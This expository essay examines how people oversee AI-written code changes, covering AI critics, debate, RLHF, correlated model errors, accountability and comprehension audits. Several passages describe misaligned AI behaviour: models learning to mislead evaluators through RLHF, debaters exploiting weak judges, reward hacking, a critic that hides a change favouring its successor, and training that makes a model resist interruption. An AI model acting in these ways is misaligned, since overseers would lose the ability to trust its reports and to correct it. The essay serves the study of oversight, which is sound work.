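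These figures come from the company that sells the tool, and they leave out the share of faults the tool misses, which is the number most relevant to an approval. A tool could comment on 54% of changes, be right nearly every time, and still overlook most of the serious faults. The closest figure to a detection rate is Anthropic's estimate, mentioned earlier, that an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and so missed about two-thirds. Those bugs had already got past the company's existing checks, so they were probably harder to find than most, but they were also the ones that did the damage.

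The table gives another reason for caution. Pull requests under 50 lines averaged 0.5 findings, or more than one per 100 lines, while those over 1,000 lines averaged 7.5, or fewer than 0.75 per 100 lines. The published figures don't show whether large changes have fewer faults per line, perhaps because they contain more routine code, or whether the tool misses more faults when there is more to read.

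The share of findings that engineers marked incorrect doesn't show how many were wrong either. An engineer in a hurry may ignore a false finding without marking it, or accept a plausible one without checking. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the findings mattered.

### Debate before a human judge

If a reviewer cannot tell whether a criticism is right, a second AI can criticise the criticism. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

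In a debate about the exception bonus, one AI might say that the bonus will make programs more reliable. The other might reply that a model could earn it by hiding errors. If the first said that the company's tests would prevent this, the second could point out that a program that hides errors still passes 35% of the time, compared with 40% for one that doesn't. The reviewer could then run the tests on both kinds of program to see which AI was right about the numbers, without having to judge the whole change.

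*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. The judge could not read it, but software showed the judge whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, the researchers also tested "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

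| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The percentages are the shares of questions the judges answered correctly. Debate did well, but the judges lacked only information, and the verified quotations gave them some of it. A reviewer usually has the whole diff and may still not understand it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AIs standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Code review falls between these cases, since the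 reviewer could in principle read everything but doesn't have time to.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a coding agent does when it proposes a change. When the AI argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge just as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. The judge was much better at recognising a wrong answer when an opponent argued against the AI.

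More recent studies have used stronger debaters and human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall. Consultancy had mixed effects and slightly lowered accuracy on average.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with 507 human participants and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

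The improvement is evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but the final score is low. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, and with only about 90 judges in this experiment, 57.6% isn't clearly better than that. Among the quarter or so of judgements with the highest confidence after a debate, 75% were correct. A company could therefore rely on a debate only when the judge is confident, and get better evidence when she isn't.

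Combining several people's judgments worked better than relying on one person's. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. This suggests that several reviewers should record their decisions on an important change before they discuss it.

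Debate helped AI judges less than human judges. It significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been chance. Before reading any debate, all the commercial models got about 85% or more of the answers right, far more than the human judges did after debate. This comparison is skewed in the models' favour because the researchers chose people so that many would start out wrong. Still, a company that cared only about accuracy on such questions would have done better to ask a model directly. Using a human judge is justified only if there are reasons not to trust the models, such as a shared fault or an interest in the result.

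The benefit of debate may also shrink as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games, one involving code with hidden backdoors. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger. These human studies show that debate can help people judge arguments, but none used pull requests, so they don't show how many faulty changes debate would stop.

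### When training rewards persuasion

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its outputs. People can rate only what they notice, so a wrong answer that looks right may be rated as highly as a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on answering questions and writing programs. Training with an imperfect reward taught the models to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the models were wrong. The researchers also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this training did not improve the models' explanations, which were generally unconvincing and led evaluators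 to say they were unsure.

So a model's persuasiveness and correctness can improve independently. A company that trains its coding agent on which pull requests people approve should expect some gain in persuasiveness that doesn't come from being more correct. There seems to be no direct replication with newer models, so the size of this effect in current coding agents is unknown.

Khan and colleagues found a similar problem without retraining a model. They generated many arguments and selected those that another model predicted would be most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because the consultants' ability to defend wrong answers improved faster than their ability to defend right ones. An opponent seems to help for the same reason that an easy check helps in the research on over-reliance. An opposing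 debater could show the judge where to look, whereas the consultant's explanation became more convincing but no easier to test.

But debate doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that used debate to train models. In one, training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learnt to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that relies on AI feedback. A company could reasonably use debate in training, but it would still need to check the judge's decisions against answers it knew to be right.

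Critics are subject to the same pressure because they also learn from people's ratings. A critic might learn to report faults that sound impressive, or to leave out those that reviewers tend to dismiss. CriticGPT had some protection because its raters knew which bugs had been planted. Without that knowledge, an engineer who rates a criticism of code she doesn't understand is partly rating how convincing the criticism sounds.

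### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes a change, explains it and reviews it, one gap in its knowledge can affect all three steps. A critic is most useful when it catches faults that the author and other critics miss.

Suppose each of two critics misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

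*m*² + *r* *m*(1 − *m*).

With *r* at 0.2, the two critics together miss 7.2% of faults. With *r* at 0.77, they miss 16.3%, so the second critic adds very little.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Three different companies developed these models, so using another developer's model to criticise a change doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Forecasting differs from code review, though, and the correlation for missed bugs could be higher or lower.

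Choosing another developer probably still helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. The same was true of models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It warns that people may defer more to AI oversight just as the remaining mistakes become harder to notice and more widely shared.

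Individual developers' records are more concrete, but anecdotal. In tests by the blogger paddo, whose logs of missed bugs came up earlier, one of Anthropic's Opus models failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a change, while a Gemini model passed them every time. Running Opus again to check the change would not have helped. On another change, no model from any developer succeeded. When paddo had other companies' models review code after Claude, about a quarter of their findings were wrong. The review data is limited because a single pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs, some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review, and Claude itself classified which findings were real.

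A company can also make critics more independent by giving them different information or different tasks. A critic that sees only the original request and the finished code can't pick up a mistake from the author's explanation. One critic could look for security flaws while another tests whether a new reward can be earned dishonestly. These methods don't help with facts that only people at the company know, so a human reviewer still has the advantage there.

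### Approving the critic

A reviewer who merges a change because an AI critic found nothing wrong is in effect relying on the critic's judgement. Adding a second critic to check the first doesn't solve this, because she then has to decide whether to trust the second. More rounds of review may not help either. InfoQ reports that one pull request on Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight. According to paddo, the automated reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink.

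People depend on others' judgement in this way all the time. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that an expert has it. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or judged every part of it. If such reliance were irrational, the physicists would have no right to believe their own result. People who insisted on thinking everything through alone would often end up with worse beliefs.

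In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that this kind of belief depends on the expert's character as well as their knowledge. The expert must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and must recognise the limits of what they know. A patient can't test her doctor's knowledge of chemistry, but medical schools and licensing bodies have tested it. Other doctors can give a second opinion, and some would have reason to say so if the first doctor were wrong.

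A reviewer can have similar grounds for trusting an AI critic. Suppose people at her company had planted 200 varied faults in realistic changes and the critic had found 180 of them. That result would give her a reason to rely on it, even for code she couldn't follow. If she merges whatever the critic clears, her chance of stopping a harmful change is roughly the critic's detection rate, which the company can measure for the kinds of fault it knows how to plant.

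The team behind Claude Code does something like this. According to paddo, it turns every past incident into a test for its automated reviewer and keeps only the adjustments that raise the reviewer's score. This gives the reviewer a track record that doesn't depend on its self-assessment. But the tests cover only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so a high score would be little evidence that the reviewer could catch a reward that slowly made a model resist interruption.

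Competence is also easier to test than honesty. A critic that recognised planted bugs as tests could report all of them and still stay silent about a change that favoured its successor. Hardwig's experts usually have colleagues and rivals who would gain from exposing them. An AI critic from the same family as the AI that wrote the change may have no such check unless the company arranges one, such as a review by another developer's model or an outside team.

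The critic is also software that an AI may have changed. If an agent rewrites the critic's instructions, the critic shouldn't be the one to approve that change, since a fault in the new instructions could affect every later review. A company has good reason to examine such a change more strictly than an ordinary one.

People who rely on an AI critic have no independent check on it if the evidence for trusting it comes from the same models. Research on AI reviewers can have this problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied how Claude models review plausible but incorrect code. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Shen, Zhang and Wang each checked 30 of the 90 pieces of code. But for one research question, Claude models also classified the reviews,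 and the paper discloses that no person checked those classifications. If Opus 5.5 consistently overlooked one kind of bad review, that part of the study might not reveal it. Someone who used the result to decide how far to trust a Claude reviewer would be relying on Claude for that decision too.

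## Accountability for approvals and checks on the reviewer's understanding

Even when tests and AI critics do nearly all the checking, companies usually want a person's name on an important change. According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. A reviewer who catches few faults that the software missed may still be useful, because others can question her afterwards, and knowing this may make her more careful. But signing can also get her blamed for a problem she couldn't have prevented.

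### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who operate automated systems can end up protecting the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by folding up in a crash. When something goes wrong, the nearest person takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

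One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve opened to relieve pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested the system contained too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

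Early accounts blamed the operators. A presidential commission agreed that their actions had turned a small fault into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators.

A reviewer can similarly be misled by a green tick beside a pull request. It shows that the tests passed, but she may take it to mean that a new reward is safe. If the trained model later resists interruption, the company's records will show who approved the change, but perhaps not who gave her twenty minutes to review it or who decided that testing the model's response to interruption was unnecessary.

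Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone who signs. A fair test is what a competent, conscientious person would have done in the same position. If almost anyone would have approved the change, punishing the reviewer won't stop her replacement from approving the next one. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed 10,000 mortgage documents a month, had no time to check them all, but he could have refused to swear that he knew what was in them.

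### Whether accountability makes people check

Holding people accountable can make them more careful if they are accountable for the right thing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid. They told some students in advance that they would have to justify their performance. Depending on the group, this meant their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, or another part of the task, such as how fast they responded.

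Students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice less often. Making students answer for other parts of the task didn't have this benefit. A company that judges its reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue therefore shouldn't expect that accountability to make them check more carefully.

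The evidence from professionals is weaker. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Mosier and others, which found that people who felt accountable checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. But this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. In a 1998 report, Mosier and others found that telling airline pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that a reminder adds little, and the same could be true of experienced engineers.

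Accountability can also make people defend a decision instead of thinking about it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and concluded that people think most self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience cares about accuracy and how the decision was reached. A reviewer whose manager obviously wants the change merged is less likely to think self-critically, because she knows which answer will please him.

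A reviewer who is held accountable only for faults that cause trouble may have little selfish reason to check. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, and an extra hour of work raises her detection rate from 5% to 30%. The hour gives her a 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% chance of catching a fault she would otherwise have approved. If she cared only about avoiding blame, the hour would be worthwhile only if the blame were at least as bad for her as losing 200 hours. If the company traced just one missed fault in ten back to its reviewer, the blame would have to be as bad as losing 2,000 hours, about a year's work. A punishment that severe would also give her a strong reason to block every change she had doubts about.

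The company could instead ask her about the review itself. Suppose it asks reviewers to explain a random 2% of approvals, and she needs the extra hour to give a good explanation. The hour is then worthwhile if giving a bad explanation would hurt her as much as losing 50 hours. Most reviewers presumably care about more than blame, but this is one reason to check how people review changes and not just wait for something to break.

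### The engineer's seal

Each U.S. state licenses professional engineers, who put their seal on drawings for projects such as bridges and public buildings. An engineer may seal a design only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. State laws vary, but the model law written by the national council of licensing boards defines the term as direct control and personal supervision.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion. She must make the engineering decisions herself or direct and supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she took no part in the design. The society's code of ethics also forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans that others prepared without their direction and control. State boards can discipline an engineer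 for sealing such plans even if the design is sound, because by sealing them she falsely claims that she supervised the work.

The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows the danger of approving a change without checking its effects. The original design hung both walkways, one above the other, from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints, because they now had to support both walkways. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings, but nobody calculated the load on those joints.

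Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the senior engineer who had sealed the structural drawings. A state appeals court upheld the decision, even though the senior engineer had left the review to others. The change was as easy to read as the one-line edit to the coding model's reward, and one line of arithmetic would have shown its flaw.

The NSPE's ethics board has applied the same standard to AI. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, it considered an engineer who used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce design documents for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board decided that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the design, though using the tools was not unethical in itself.

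Under this standard, someone who first saw an AI-written change as a finished diff could not sign for it. The natural person to sign would be the engineer who requested the change, as long as she had also made the important design decisions. That would help with the problem described earlier, where the engineer and the reviewer each assume that the other understands the change. But in that example, the agent made a design decision when it chose a bonus of 0.2 for programs that raise no exception. An engineer who gave the agent a broad goal and approved the result would have trouble claiming responsible charge.

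The seal also depends on things that AI companies lack. Civil engineers have building codes and a mature theory of how structures carry loads. Bodkin and colleagues describe similar rules for nuclear operators, drug manufacturers and people who certify financial statements, and note that these cover systems whose principles are well understood. An examiner couldn't yet write a comparable test of how a reward will shape a model. A licence also gives an engineer some protection when she refuses to sign, because her employer knows she could lose it, but no board licenses reviewers at AI companies.

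The Claude Code team has a looser rule, "You land it, you own it". According to @IT, someone who merges a small or medium-sized change usually fixes it if it causes a problem, while incident reviews examine the whole system rather than look for someone to blame. This gives people a reason to care about the result without making them a crumple zone. It requires much less than responsible charge, though, because a person can own a fault without having understood the change, particularly if Claude writes the fix.

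### How reviewers lose the knowledge they need

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job removes the practice people need to supervise it. In the industrial control rooms she wrote about, designers automated the tasks they could and left operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. Before automation, operators had kept up the skills for both jobs by running the plant themselves.

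Bainbridge explained that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. An operator who has been controlling a plant also knows what state it is in, because she has just been making decisions about it. Someone who has only been watching has to work this out during an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

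She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant still had skills they had learned through manual control, which later generations might never acquire. AI companies could have the same problem. An engineer who wrote training code for ten years may be very good at supervising the agents that write it now, but the company can infer little from that about how well someone who has only ever supervised agents would do.

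Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe evidence that experts also rely on AI too much, especially when a task is slightly outside their expertise. Their example is an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. People who review changes to AI systems are often in a similar position. For example, a specialist in data filtering may have to approve code that depends on details of the hardware.

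The most relevant experiment on learning is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not a particular library for running several tasks at once. All of them used the library to complete two short coding tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. The engineers then took a quiz on the library's concepts and on reading and debugging code.

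Engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which is worrying because finding faults is a large part of a reviewer's job. Those using the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been chance.

The gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen engineer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. Because the study had only 52 participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

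*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that engineers who stayed engaged with the material kept more of the learning than those who delegated the work to the assistant. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

Other trials show that AI doesn't always harm learning. In one with 211 people, those who had an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials totaling 1,222 people, AI assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without help (*d* of about −0.42). The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

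Shen and Tamkin's result therefore gives companies a good reason to worry about how new engineers learn, but it is only indirect evidence about experts. Participants learnt less about something new during a single session, which doesn't show that an engineer forgets what she already knows after a year of supervising agents. Still, experts at AI companies constantly have to learn new things as the code changes, and they may learn less from changes that an agent wrote for them.

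The best direct evidence about experts comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, and other things may have changed too, such as the doctors' workload or mix of patients. Still, it's some evidence that experienced people can get worse at spotting faults within months.

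Teams can also lose knowledge that no individual had in full. Anthropic describes how engineers used to ask whoever had written a piece of code about it, while the new norm is "Ask Claude first". According to a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, such slow conversations helped maintain a team's shared understanding. An engineer who wanted to change a colleague's storage system had to read the code and ask questions, and both of them learnt something. Asking Claude is faster, but the colleague no longer finds out what other people misunderstand about the system.

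### Comprehension audits

If understanding can fade without anyone noticing, a company could test its staff's understanding directly. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin et al., 2026) proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which Bodkin and colleagues describe as a critical level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. Organisations would regularly test staff without AI to check that they were still above the threshold, and would take corrective action if they weren't.

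The threshold is harder to locate. For a reviewer whose job is to filter out bad changes, one natural minimum is that she must be more likely to object to a faulty change than to a good one. Otherwise, her approval gives the company no reason to think the change is good. But understanding probably declines gradually, and a reviewer who barely meets this minimum would still miss most faults. A company would need a much higher threshold for a change that could make a model resist interruption than for one that speeds up a chart. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that the proposal doesn't explain how to apply the threshold at the most advanced AI companies.

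Their own comprehension audits are meant to fill that gap. Auditors examine a "contribution", such as a new dataset, a change to how a company trains its models, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may involve many pull requests, or hundreds of AI agents working at once. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

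The auditors should ideally come from outside the company and have as much technical knowledge as its own experts. They would choose some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed signs of poor review. After studying the work in private, they would call in the contributors at short notice for an oral examination of perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Auditors could use AI to prepare, but would have to understand the work well enough to justify their own conclusions.

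The audit requires three levels of understanding. In the exception-bonus example, the questions might be as follows.

| Required level | What it covers | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed | Why is the bonus 0.2, and what happens if a program never starts? |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | What happened to the pass rate in the trial run? |
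| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | None that goes beyond what the industry generally understands |

No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions adequately. The auditors also look for evidence that someone understood the work when the team approved it, so studying the night before the audit shouldn't be enough. If an expert leaves, the people who continue to build on her work have to learn it themselves. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving them two months to do so.

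A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fixes a lesser gap in knowledge, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail it. The team then has to stop developing the contribution, and the company can't release or use any system that depends on it until the problem is fixed and the auditors have checked the fix. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the company can have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

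Bodkin and colleagues want the process to be blameless, with no effect on performance reviews. They argue that this and making the contributors responsible as a group both prevent the audits from creating moral crumple zones. A blameless process may weaken the personal incentive to prepare, although the students in the accountability experiment only had to explain themselves.

### How much an audit would reveal

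An auditor who chooses contributions at random can detect a widespread problem with a small sample. Suppose a share *p* of contributions would fail, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance that *n* audits all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have about a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of catching at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues use this to argue that 17 audits a quarter would be modest but useful. They would be much less useful for catching a rarer problem.

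| Share of contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 459 |

If all 17 audits passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 16% by the 5% standard used earlier for track records. Random audits are also unlikely to find one particular dangerous change. If a company completed 500 contributions in a quarter, including one that nobody understood, 17 random audits would have a 3.4% chance of including it. To do better, auditors would have to rely on warning signs, such as a team that rarely questions what its agents produce.

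No AI company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. It would also measure how often two auditors agreed, with a target of at least 90%.

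Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no problems, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits failed to catch those who didn't. To find out, the company could plant known cases. For example, it could ask volunteers to defend a contribution they had never worked on, after a day's preparation with an AI. If experienced auditors often passed these volunteers, passing a real audit would be weak evidence of understanding.

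Passing an audit also doesn't show that someone would catch a harmful change. The performance tests in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) measure that more directly, by checking whether overseers detect and correct faulty outputs. An audit may be better at showing whether someone could handle a fault that testers hadn't thought to plant. Ideally, a company would run both on the same people, which would also show whether those who do well in an audit catch more faults.

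For changes to training, the audits' most serious weakness is that they require people to understand very little about why a model behaves as it does. This leniency is necessary because nearly every team would otherwise fail, but people worry about such changes because of what a model will learn from a reward. The engineers behind the exception bonus could pass by explaining the code and the trial results accurately, even if the model later learned something from the reward that nobody had predicted. Under the audit rules, an error of scientific judgement does not count as a failure of comprehension.

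An auditor could still use the higher levels well. Under the rules, contributors are expected to explain how their code might fail and defend how they tested it. The auditor could fairly ask, "How could a model earn this bonus without writing better programs?" This question is about the design and doesn't require a theory of neural networks. The result may depend on whether the auditor thinks to ask it.

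Using the industry's general understanding as the standard has another problem. If researchers at every company come to depend on AI to interpret their models, that understanding could decline, lowering the standard for the audits. A fixed list of questions that contributors must be able to answer would make such a decline easier to notice.

Delays from failed audits would probably cost a company far more than the auditors' time. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits would produce about four failures, each of which could hold up a release. A company racing its competitors would have a strong reason to choose lenient auditors or to argue that each gap was minor. Auditors have few AI companies to work with, so losing access to one would matter to them. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection is a legal requirement that applies to all competitors and doesn't let a company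 choose its own auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

### Whether anyone needs a complete mental model

The team behind Claude Code takes a very different view of how much people need to know. In their post on code review, Osmani, Lunt and Wang write that review serves both to find and fix problems before release and to "build shared context and codebase understanding across the team". They say that nobody on the team has a complete mental model of Claude Code, and *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) quotes them as adding "we don't think anyone needs to".

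They have a reasonable argument for this. Claude can explain any part of the code in a few minutes, and the explanation describes the code as it is that day. Human documentation goes out of date, and so do people's memories of code they wrote a year ago. The team also works mostly in open channels, where anyone can see what others are building and comment on it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, expects people to become even less involved in the details. Bodkin and colleagues quote him describing a stage Anthropic is pushing towards, where "you steer by intent and monitor by exception".

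The pseudonymous blogger claudenews objects that saying nobody needs a complete mental model is a much stronger claim than saying a team can usually manage without one. The blogger also asks how the team would notice when Claude was confidently wrong, since Claude writes both the code and the explanations.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* suggests that how closely to review code depends on what happens if it breaks, how long it will be used, and how many people need to understand it. Someone working alone on a prototype with no users can rely heavily on tests and read only the parts that matter. By those criteria, code that trains a company's main models should get much closer attention, because many people depend on it and a fault could affect every later model.

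Bodkin and colleagues and the Claude Code team disagree less than it first appears, since neither expects any one person to understand a whole system. Bodkin and colleagues want the people responsible for each contribution to collectively understand it, without help, when they approve it. The Claude Code team is content for people to get that understanding later, with Claude's help, when they need it.

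Asking for an explanation when you need one works well if you know what to ask and can trust the answer. An engineer fixing a broken menu meets both conditions because she can see what is wrong and test whether the explanation leads to a fix. Someone who doesn't know that a reward has taught a model to avoid interruption has no reason to ask about it. Even if she suspected a problem, she might have to ask the model she was worried about, or another trained on the same reward.

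Bainbridge described this situation, in which people need their own knowledge most when the automation has failed. A company could accept the Claude Code team's argument for most of its software and still require that some people be able to explain certain parts without help. The obvious candidates are the code that calculates rewards, the permissions that stop agents from merging their own changes, and the controls for halting a training run. Those people would need regular practice, perhaps by making some of the changes themselves, even when an agent could make them faster.
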